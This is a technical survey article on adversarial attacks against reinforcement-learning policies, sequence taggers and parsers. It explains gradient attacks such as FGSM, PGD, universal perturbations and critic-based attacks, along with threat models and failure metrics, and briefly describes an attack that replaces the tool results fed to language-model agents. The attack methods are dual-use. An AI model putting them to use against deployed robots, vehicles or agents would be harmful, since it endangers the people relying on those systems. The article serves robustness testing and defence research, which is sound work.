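# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents, sequence taggers and structured predictors

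## How attacking policies, taggers and structured predictors differs from attacking a classifier

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, kept small or limited by set rules, that makes the trained model (the victim) fail. Most research on such attacks has dealt with classifiers, especially networks that assign a single label, such as "panda", to an image. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has learned by trial and error from rewards and chooses a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A sequence tagger labels every word in a sentence. A structured predictor returns an object with many linked parts, such as a parse tree that shows the grammar of a sentence, or a label for each pixel of a street scene.

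Attacks designed for classifiers work up to a point on policies, taggers and structured predictors, because most of these are also neural networks, with gradients that an attacker can follow. A classifier fails when it does not predict the one correct label for its input, but this definition of failure does not carry over to the other systems. A tester who uses it can miss the worst attacks on an agent, and can count a parser's correct output as errors caused by an attack.

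### The attack on a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, on every network in the study, they found a change that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks trained separately from scratch. The search relies on a premise the researchers state explicitly, that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows.

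Later work mostly turns the search round: it fixes the size of the change and asks for the most harm. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the victim's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ a loss that is high when the network is wrong. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm determines how that size is measured. Under the max norm ($\ell_\infty$), no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), a few pixels may change more if the rest change less.

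Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step answer, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, an attacker under a max-norm limit of $\varepsilon$ raises it most by moving every pixel the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so the same $\varepsilon$ produces a larger shift in an image with more pixels. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, which people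 could still read easily.

Networks are not straight lines, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any disallowed result to the nearest allowed input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better. For a classifier, PGD with random restarts therefore gives a fair estimate of the worst case at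 one image, provided the gradients are informative. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes several published defences that had only hidden useful gradients from the attacker, and attacks that worked around this soon broke them.

Both formulas need a label $y$ that stays correct while $x$ changes, and a loss that stands in for the harm done.

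### Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

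$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many attacks also use two further functions, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only after that:

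$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

A learned estimate of $Q$ is a critic.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall. Turning left takes it to a charging dock, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Turning right takes it to a ledge and gives no reward. From the ledge it can go back to the hall, again for no reward, or forward into a pit, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the trained policy turn left in the hall and go back from the ledge. Then $V(\text{hall}) = 10$ and $V(\text{ledge}) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The action-value of turning right in the hall is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and the action-value of going forward from the ledge is −10.

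Real agents seldom have direct access to the state. A game-playing agent gets pixels, a robot gets camera images and joint readings. The closest counterpart to FGSM on a classifier alters this observation and leaves the state alone: the ball in a video game stays where it is, while the agent receives a slightly wrong picture of it. (Wu and colleagues list the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself as other targets.)

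Such attacks first appeared in 2017, a few years after those on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, describe their work as the first on adversarial examples against an already trained agent; an earlier report had dealt with interference during training. They applied FGSM to agents playing four Atari games, and a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, in many cases cut the return by half or more. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently developed attacks on an agent for the Atari game Pong. Research on attacking agents and research on attacking classifiers stayed separate for some time. The 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues describes some thirty attacks but covers only classification, leaving reinforcement learning to later authors.

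### Taggers and structured predictors

Named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and sorting them by type, is a common example of sequence tagging. A name can run over several words, so the tags have to show where each name starts and stops. In the BIO scheme, B- marks the first word of a name, I- marks each further word of the same name, and O marks every word outside a name. With tags for persons (PER), organisations (ORG) and locations (LOC), a sentence looks like this:

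| Maria | Lopez | joined | Siemens | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC | I-LOC |

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* describes a competition for such taggers that uses this scheme and counts a name as correct only if the prediction matches it exactly. The data for the following year's competition look similar but follow an older convention. According to *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, B- appears there only when two names of the same type are adjacent, so "Maria" would have the tag I-PER. A tester who confuses the two conventions will count errors that no attack caused.

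Tagging is also a simple case of structured prediction. In the general form that Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) give in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, the model computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each complete output $y$ out of a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of possible outputs. A procedure called the decoder returns the output with the highest score,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} f_y(x),$$

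and a task loss $L(\hat{y}, y)$ measures how bad it is to return $\hat{y}$ when $y$ is correct. The set $\mathcal{Y}$ is usually enormous. The CoNLL-2003 data have a fourth type for miscellaneous names, which makes nine tags in all, and nine tags over the seven words above allow $9^7$, or nearly 4.8 million, different taggings. A practical decoder does not list them. It relies on scores that break up into small pieces, such as one score per word plus one per pair of neighbouring tags. The winning output jumps from one tagging to another as the scores change, so the task loss gives an attacker no useful gradient, and a smoother surrogate loss has to take its place.

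### A policy's mistakes shape what it sees next

An agent has to continue from the state its error led to, whereas a classifier's error on one image does not affect how it classifies the next.

Suppose an attacker alters the robot's observation in the hall so that the robot turns right. This error alone lowers the expected return only from 10 (the nominal return, without an attack) to 8.1, because the robot will walk back. But the robot now stands on the ledge, and a second altered observation sends it into the pit. The attacked return is $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$. Most of the damage comes from the second error, which the attacker could not have caused without the first.

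An attacker can plan ahead, which sometimes means leaving the victim alone. Suppose a robot at the door of the hall can either enter or wait, with no reward for either. An attacker who overturns every choice keeps the robot outside forever, for a return of 0. An attacker who lets it in and then attacks twice reduces the return to −8.1. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in a grid world, where the best route to the reward and the worst route to the penalty pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who pushes the victim away from its preferred action at every step therefore cannot produce the lowest return. To find the attack that does, the attacker has to solve its own decision process, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which it alters what the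 agent observes but not the true state.

Timing also seems to matter in trained agents, though the evidence here comes from one game. Kos and Song altered Pong frames with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect. Altering only the frames in which the agent's own value estimate exceeded a threshold, about 120 per episode, was much more effective. They reason that the value is high when the agent is close to scoring. Another possible explanation is that high-value frames probably come in runs, and altering several frames in a row may do more harm than altering the same number spread out. In either case, the two attacks did very different damage with the same $\varepsilon$ and nearly the same number of altered frames. A budget for attacking a policy therefore has to specify when and how often the attacker may act, which a budget for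 a single image does not.

### A structured output can fail in part

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a tagger's output can be partly right. If the tagger above gives "York" the tag O, it mislabels one word in seven and misses one name out of three. The Hamming loss, which is the share of wrong tags, is then 1/7. The 0-1 loss is 1, because it counts any output with an error as wrong.

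Whether errors are counted by word or by sentence can change how strong an attack looks. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, attacked a dependency parser, a program that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on (its head). Their attack, which rewrites whole sentences, roughly doubled the share of sentences with at least one error, from 40.7% to 89.0%. The share of words given a wrong head rose about fivefold, from 4.6% to 24.1%.

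The parts of an output also depend on one another, which can help either the attacker or the defender. For example, "Florence Ford" could be a person, or a city followed by a car maker. Suppose a tagger scores "Florence" at 2.0 for B-PER and 1.8 for B-LOC, and "Ford" at 1.5 for I-PER and 1.2 for B-ORG, and all other tags score far lower. The decoder adds up the scores and allows I-PER only after a PER tag. It chooses the person, which totals 3.5, over the city and company, which total 3.0.

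If an attacker lowers the B-PER score of "Florence" by 0.3, to 1.7, a model that tagged each word separately would switch to B-LOC. The decoder keeps B-PER because the person-name reading still scores higher, 3.2 to 3.0. If the attacker instead lowers the score by 0.6, the person-name reading falls to 2.9 and the decoder changes both tags, even though the scores of "Ford" are unchanged and I-PER is still its best tag on its own. Richer tagging schemes tie neighbouring tags more closely. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016) uses one with an extra tag for the last word of a multi-word name, so after a word tagged as inside a name, the next word can only continue or end that name.

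Some taggers pick each tag separately, but they usually still read the whole sentence first, so changing one word can shift the tag scores of other words.

### The correct output can change, or may not exist

FGSM and PGD raise the loss against a fixed $y$. For an image, $y$ stays correct as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. But the smallest change an attacker can make to the words of a sentence is to add, remove or replace one, and that may change the correct output. If an attacker replaces "Siemens" with "Anna" in the tagged sentence, the correct tag changes from B-ORG to B-PER, so a tagger that outputs B-PER has not made an error.

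Parsing is even more sensitive. In Han and colleagues' example, changing "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer" gives a grammatical sentence with a different correct parse. In practice, a gradient step picks the nearest word and may produce the ungrammatical "I fires a writer". After such a step, the attacker no longer has a correct parse from which to compute the loss, so PGD cannot continue. To deal with this, Han and colleagues use two other parsers, and count a rewritten sentence as a success when those two produce the same parse and the victim produces a different one. This method is only as reliable as the two parsers. When people with linguistic training checked 50 of the rewritten sentences, they found that the victim had chosen the wrong head for 18.3% of the words and made errors in 72% of the sentences, compared with 24.1% and 89.0% by the automatic count. The sample is small, but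 the gap suggests that the two parsers were wrong in some of the cases counted as the victim's errors.

The risk that a perturbation will change the correct output comes more from the input being text than from the output being structured. An invisible change to a street scene doesn't change any pixel's correct label, so an attack on image segmentation can keep the original $y$.

There may be no single correct action for a policy to take. Huang and colleagues needed a $y$ for the FGSM formula, so they used the action to which the policy gave the most weight, assuming that the policy plays well. The attack then pushes the agent away from its first choice, which does not necessarily lower its return. In Pong, for example, Kos and Song checked the six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and no movement. An attack can switch the agent from one action to its duplicate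 without changing anything on the screen.

An attack can even increase a poorly trained agent's return. If the robot had learned to go forward on the ledge, an altered observation that changed that action would send it back to the hall and raise its return from −10 to 9.

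## Deciding what the attacker may do and what counts as failure

The robot in the hall ended up in the pit only because the attacker could alter two of its observations instead of one. A result like this can't be interpreted without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the victim, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. The tester also has to choose a measure of failure in advance.

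### The channel

The channel is the point at which the attacker reaches the system. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five channels for a single agent. If the agent is a self-driving car about to change lanes, an attacker can alter the camera image (the observation) or reverse the steering command (the action). The other three channels are in the environment. The attacker can move the surrounding cars after the victim has decided but before it acts (the current state), make them behave differently during the manoeuvre (the transition), or move them afterwards (the next state). In the last case, the victim at least sees the new traffic before its next decision.

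Attacks on observations and attacks on dynamics test different things. An altered observation does harm only if it changes the policy's actions. Altered dynamics change what happens next whatever the policy does, so even an agent that responds as well as possible may lose return. Observations and actions are easier to attack in a simulator because the tester only has to change the policy's inputs or outputs. Attacking the other channels requires changing the simulator itself.

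Some systems have further channels. In a team of agents, an attacker may alter the messages between agents. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) studies teams of language-model agents and lets the attacker replace the results that web searches and other tools return to one agent. In a game, the attacker may be an opponent who uses only legal moves. For a tagger or parser, the channel is the text, and the attacker needs rules about which word changes are valid.

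It also helps to list what the attacker may not do. *WMAttack* (2026), a study of agents that rely on a learned model of their environment, rules out changes to the environment's dynamics, the rewards, the victim's parameters and the training data, so any loss of return must come from the altered images. Tampering with the data or rewards used in training is a different threat, known as poisoning.

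### Access

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, list six things an attacker may know: the training data, the observations, the learning algorithm, the learned policy, the agent's actions and the rewards. A white-box attacker knows all six. The survey describes this as often unrealistic but useful as a worst case. However, it is a worst case only in what the attacker knows, because a weak white-box attack may still miss most of the damage a better one would do.

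Researchers label lower levels of access differently. Demontis and colleagues use "black-box" only for an attacker with no knowledge of the system and "gray-box" for one with partial knowledge, while Schott and colleagues let a black-box attacker watch the victim act. A tester should therefore say which of the six items the attacker has.

An attacker without the victim's weights can train a surrogate and hope that an attack on it also works on the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who has only recordings of the task done safely, which need not show the victim. The attacker uses them to train a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints, then tests every candidate change to the observations on these two models, with no extra queries to the victim.

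*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two attackers that target a team of agents. One can read and alter the agents' observations, and the other can alter them without reading them. Neither can see the agents' actions or rewards, or query their policies. Either can still try to make the agents disagree, for instance about which enemy is the weakest.

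### The budget

If $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$, a typical budget for attacking a policy is

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\delta_t \ne 0] \le B,$$

where the second part counts the steps at which the attacker acts. *Evo-Attacker* has a limit of this second kind: at most $B$ altered tool results in a whole run, which forces the attacker to pick the moments that matter. For teams, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on the number of agents whose observations the attacker can alter.

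The same $\varepsilon$ can mean different things. It has a fixed meaning for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, but a robot's observation may mix angles with distances. A limit of 0.1 then allows a change of about six degrees in a joint angle measured in radians and ten centimetres in a position measured in metres. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on whether the limit applies before or after the victim rescales its inputs.

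Budgets for attacks on dynamics are even harder to compare. Schott and colleagues point out that most simulators cannot replay a step without the attack to show which state would have followed, so researchers usually limit the size of the attacker's action and don't measure how much it changes the state.

### The aim

With $x$ for the true observation and $x'$ for the altered one, Schott and colleagues separate three main objectives:

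$$\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(x'), \pi(x)\big), \qquad \min_{x'} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(x'), g(x)\big), \qquad \min_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

An attacker may push the policy away from what it would normally do, or pull it towards a chosen behaviour $g$, such as a particular action. The attacker may instead look for the attack strategy $\xi$ that gives the lowest expected return. An attacker may also try to make the episode reach a chosen state, such as a car against a guardrail, by minimising the distance to that state.

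An attack can ruin the victim's performance without achieving the attacker's goal, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of the two is measured. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three surgical robot policies trained to imitate a human operator. In one task the robot removed pieces of foam from a soft model of a wound, and the researchers used PGD to try to steer one joint in a chosen direction. The policies' success rates fell from 90%, 90% and 70% to 20%, 0% and 0%, with ten trials for each. But the joint's movement shifted by only 0.8% in the chosen direction for one policy, and slightly the wrong way for the other two.

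### Attacking a system that is running

A tester with a simulator can pause it, try many altered observations and keep the one that most harms the agent's performance. An attacker of a live system cannot rewind the episode, sees only current and past observations, and has to finish altering each observation before the agent acts on it.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, worked out what these limits mean for Atari games. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. One of their Pong agents needs some of that time to respond, which leaves the attacker about 16.3 milliseconds. FGSM needs only 1.3 milliseconds, but it computes its change from the complete stack of four frames that the agent uses to make each decision. By the time the fourth frame arrives, the agent has already stored the first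 three, so the attacker would have to rewrite its memory. Tekgul and Marchal rule this out, since an attacker who can write to the victim's memory does not need subtle perturbations. An earlier method avoids recomputing by averaging gradients over the first part of each episode, but this takes more than five seconds, far longer than the time between frames.

Their solution is to do the work beforehand. A universal perturbation is a single change $r$ that misleads the victim on nearly any input. The attacker, who has white-box access, records one episode and keeps the critical states, those in which the victim's action-values differ most between actions. Starting from $r = 0$, the attacker goes through these states one by one. Wherever adding $r$ leaves the preferred action unchanged, the attacker finds the smallest addition that changes it, adds this to $r$, and clips the result to the budget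 $\varepsilon$. The passes continue until the fooling rate,

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_a Q(s+r,a) \ne \arg\max_a Q(s,a)\Big],$$

reaches 95% on the set $D$ of kept states, or a limit on the number of passes runs out.

One version of the attack, UAP-S, has a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the frame stack. The other, UAP-O, adds the same pattern to every frame. For the Pong agent, computing the patterns before the game took about 36 seconds for UAP-S and 138 seconds for UAP-O. During the game the attacker only adds the stored pattern, which takes 0.027 milliseconds.

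At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, UAP-S lowered the Pong agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, and UAP-O lowered it to −19.8. In Freeway, they lowered a similar agent's score from 34 to 2.1 and 4.0, respectively. Random noise of the same size had little effect. Across three games and three training algorithms, UAP-S at least halved the return once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.004. FGSM usually did more damage, but the fixed pattern is faster. On two simulated walking robots, the attacks needed $\varepsilon \ge 0.2$ to work well. The attacker used only the victim's critic in those tests, and an observation that the critic rates poorly does not always lead to a poor action.

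In later experiments, limiting the attacker to a fixed pattern weakened the attack more. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that carries a memory of past frames from step to step. With a budget of 24/255, about nine times the earlier one, Tekgul and Marchal's kind of attack lowered the agent's Pong score only from 21 to 18. On a walking task, though, it was the second strongest of six attacks and cut the reward by 23%. Wang and colleagues' own attack, which computes 32 patterns in advance and mixes them afresh for each frame, was stronger on both tasks and lowered the Pong score to 3. These results are averages over five episodes.

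On the surgical robot, Jin and colleagues' fixed pattern took 0.1 milliseconds per image and reduced the three policies' success rates at removing foam from 90% to 60%, 90% to 50%, and 70% to 0%. PGD, recomputed for each image, reduced all three rates to zero, but took from 84 milliseconds to about five seconds per image depending on the policy and task, which visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average and the fixed pattern after 6.3. A third attack used a small network trained in advance to produce a new change for each image. It took 4 to 20 milliseconds and also reduced success to zero, but it had no hard limit on the size of the change, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

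### Measuring failure in an agent

The simplest measure is the share of actions changed, meaning the share of steps at which the victim acts differently than it would have on the true observation. This share can be high even when the attack does no harm, and not only because of duplicate actions like those in Pong. Suppose a robot has to cross an empty room to a dock worth 10, two squares to the right and two squares up, and its policy is to go right until it reaches the wall and then up. An attacker makes it go up on the first and third steps, so it moves up, right, up, right. Half its actions have changed, but it still arrives on the fourth step, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, the same as without the attack.

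In trained agents, too, a larger change in actions does not always mean a larger loss of reward. For continuous actions, such as joint forces, researchers often measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the share of changed actions. The divergence is zero when the attack leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' walking task, two attacks shifted the actions almost equally, by 0.753 and 0.775, but one reduced the reward by 1.8% and the other by 18.8%. The attack with the largest shift, 1.35, reduced the reward by 17.4%, while their own attack shifted the actions by 1.13 and reduced it by 26.1%.

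The attacked return measures the harm directly, but papers calculate percentage drops differently. Wang and colleagues divide the lost return by the nominal return, so a fall from 21 to 3 in Pong is a drop of 86%. By that formula, a fall from 21 to −21 would be a drop of 200%, but Tekgul and Marchal call it 100%. Reporting both the nominal and attacked returns avoids this confusion.

An average return can also hide rare disasters. If an attack sends the robot in the hall into the pit in one episode out of twenty and fails in the rest, the mean return only falls from 10 to 9.05. Where some states are dangerous, the tester should also report the unsafe rate, which is the share of episodes that reach a dangerous state. Here it rises from 0 to 5%. The tester needs a definition of "unsafe" to measure this rate, but the attacker may not have it. In the attack from recorded demonstrations, the tester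 uses the true safety labels only to score the result.

### Measuring failure in a tagger or a segmented image

Token accuracy is one minus the Hamming loss. Entity F1 looks at whole names, with boundaries and type both correct. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted names that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of true names that the tagger found, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The sentence "Maria Lopez left Siemens on Friday after nine good years" has ten words and names one person and one organisation. If an attack changes the tag of "Lopez" from I-PER to O, nine of the ten tags are still correct, so token accuracy is 90%. But the tagger now predicts the person "Maria", which is wrong, and the organisation "Siemens", which is right. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so entity F1 is 50%.

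Other single-tag errors give different F1 scores. If "Lopez" becomes B-PER, the tagger predicts three names, only one of them correct, and F1 falls to 40%. If it misses "Siemens", F1 is 67%. Token accuracy is 90% in every case. If the attack made the tagger output O for every word, the tagger would find no names, but token accuracy would still be 70%. For a whole test set, the tester adds up the counts over all sentences before computing F1.

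For an image with a label for each pixel, the usual measure is mean intersection over union (mean IoU). For a class $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c},$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels correctly labelled $c$, $FP_c$ those wrongly labelled $c$, and $FN_c$ those of class $c$ that received another label. The mean is over the classes. Suppose a street scene has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, and an attack turns the whole pedestrian into road. Pixel accuracy is still 90%. The IoU is 90% for road and 0 for pedestrian, which gives a mean of 45%.

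With twenty classes instead of two, an attack that hid every pedestrian would lower mean IoU by only about five points. If that is the attacker's aim, the tester should report pedestrian IoU separately.

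## Perturbing a policy's observations one step at a time

The simplest attacks on a policy perturb each observation independently. At each step, the attacker uses the current state and the victim's network to compute a change within the budget. These attacks differ mainly in the attacker's objective, which can determine whether an agent looks robust or vulnerable.

### Pushing the policy off its preferred action

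As Huang and colleagues did in 2017, an attacker can reuse a classifier attack by treating the policy's preferred action as the correct label. Let $s_0$ be the true state, $a^*$ the action the policy prefers there, and $\hat{s}$ the altered observation. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\hat{s}-s_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \pi(a^*|\hat{s}).$$

A single FGSM step on every frame gives an approximate solution. Some of the game-playing agents in this research are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output an action-value for each action instead of a probability. The attacker then converts the values with the softmax function,

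$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}},$$

where a lower temperature $T$ puts more of the probability on the best action.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the SA-MDP, replaced the single step with ten steps of PGD. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An undefended DQN agent's score in Pong fell from 21 to −21, with no variation over 50 episodes. Its score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

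Qiaoben and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this attack with an Atari agent whose best action is to stay and shoot. Staying without shooting can get the agent killed, but an attacker who only pushes it away from its first choice may make it take a harmless action instead. The attack also requires a discrete set of actions. A walking robot's policy outputs a continuous value for each joint, so the attacker has no action label to push the policy away from and needs a different objective.

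### Looking for the action with the lowest value

An attacker with a critic can aim at the return itself, by looking for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest value in the true state:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} Q\big(s_0, \pi(\hat{s})\big), \qquad s^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(s^k - \eta \nabla_{s^k} Q\big(s_0, \pi(s^k)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps the result within the budget. The first argument of $Q$ stays fixed at $s_0$ because the attack changes the robot's observation but not its position.

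An earlier version of this attack used the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ instead, so that both arguments varied. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_s Q(s,\pi(s)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}, \qquad \nabla_s Q(s_0,\pi(s)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

The extra term $\partial Q/\partial s$ pulls the attacker towards observations of bad states, which need not lead to bad actions.

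Suppose a robot stands $s_0 = 1$ metre from a cliff, and its policy is to retreat at speed $\pi(s) = 3 - s$, so it moves faster when it is closer to the edge. Let $Q(s,a) = 5s + 2a$, so the value increases with both distance and retreat speed. Without an attack, the robot retreats at speed 2, for a value of 9. The attacker can change the observed distance by up to 0.5 metres.

With the correct gradient, the attacker minimises $Q(1, 3-s) = 11 - 2s$ and raises the observed distance to 1.5. The robot retreats at only 1.5, and the value falls from 9 to 8. With the other gradient, the attacker minimises $Q(s, 3-s) = 6 + 3s$ and lowers the observed distance to 0.5. The robot is still a metre from the edge and now retreats at 2.5, so the true value rises to 10, even though the attacker's objective drops from 9 to 7.5.

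Zhang and colleagues report that the corrected gradient works better in practice, but some agents have no suitable critic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, learns only the state value $V(s)$, so for PPO agents they had the attacker minimise $V(\hat{s})$. This repeats the mistake in the cliff example, because it finds an observation of a bad state. Even a proper critic can mislead the attacker if it is inaccurate or its gradients are uninformative.

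### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. The attacker looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most, measured by the KL divergence. Policies for continuous control usually draw each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$. If its covariance $\Sigma$ does not depend on the state, the attacker solves

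$$\max_{\hat{s}} \big(\mu(s_0)-\mu(\hat{s})\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s_0)-\mu(\hat{s})\big).$$

Plain gradient ascent fails if it starts from the true observation. At $\hat{s} = s_0$ the difference is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search never moves. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from this point.

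The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to joints where the policy normally varies little. A shift of 0.2 counts as $(0.2/0.1)^2 = 4$ for a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.16 for a joint with a standard deviation of 0.5. These weights do not depend on the reward, so the attacker will concentrate on the first joint even if it hardly matters and the second keeps the robot upright.

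### Training a critic for the attack

In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker trains a new critic for the finished policy. The name Sarsa comes from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the victim without interference, records these five items at each step, and trains $Q_\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q_\theta(s_i',a_i') - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q_\theta(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

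The first sum makes the critic consistent from one step to the next. For the robot on the ledge, going back should be worth 0.9 times as much as turning left in the hall. The second sum penalises large changes in the critic's value when the action changes slightly. $B(a_i)$ is a small set around the recorded action, for example within 0.05 of it on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, a sharp dip in the critic's output could lead the attacker to an action that does no real harm.

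The attacker then runs the critic attack with $Q_\theta$ and the corrected gradient. Robust Sarsa does not need the victim's own critic, but it still needs the policy's weights because the gradient passes through the policy.

The penalty usually helps, sometimes a great deal. On a PPO agent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward, a Sarsa critic lowered the return to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. On an inverted pendulum controlled by an agent trained with a different algorithm, the critic without the penalty left the full reward of 1,000 intact, while the one with it lowered the reward to 92. However, on an undefended PPO agent in Humanoid, the critic without the penalty was stronger, lowering the return to 716 compared with 1,036 with the penalty. A tester can train both critics with little extra work, since the policy is fixed and the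 critic needs only recorded steps.

### Comparing the attacks on undefended robots

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on undefended PPO agents in three simulated walking tasks. They rescaled the robots' readings and let the attacks change each reading by up to 0.075 in Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 in Walker2d. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, and a lower return means a stronger attack.

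| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

In the combined attack, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative of the action difference. The researchers tried several weights and reported the lowest return any of them produced.

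In Walker2d, Robust Sarsa reduced the agent's return by 80%, while none of the first three attacks reduced it by more than 4%, so a tester who stopped after those three would have called the agent robust. The figures in the critic column come from minimising $V(\hat{s})$, so they show how poor that substitute is and don't measure the corrected attack. In Humanoid, the average return was higher under random noise than without an attack, but the unattacked returns had a standard deviation of more than 1,000, so the difference may be due to chance.

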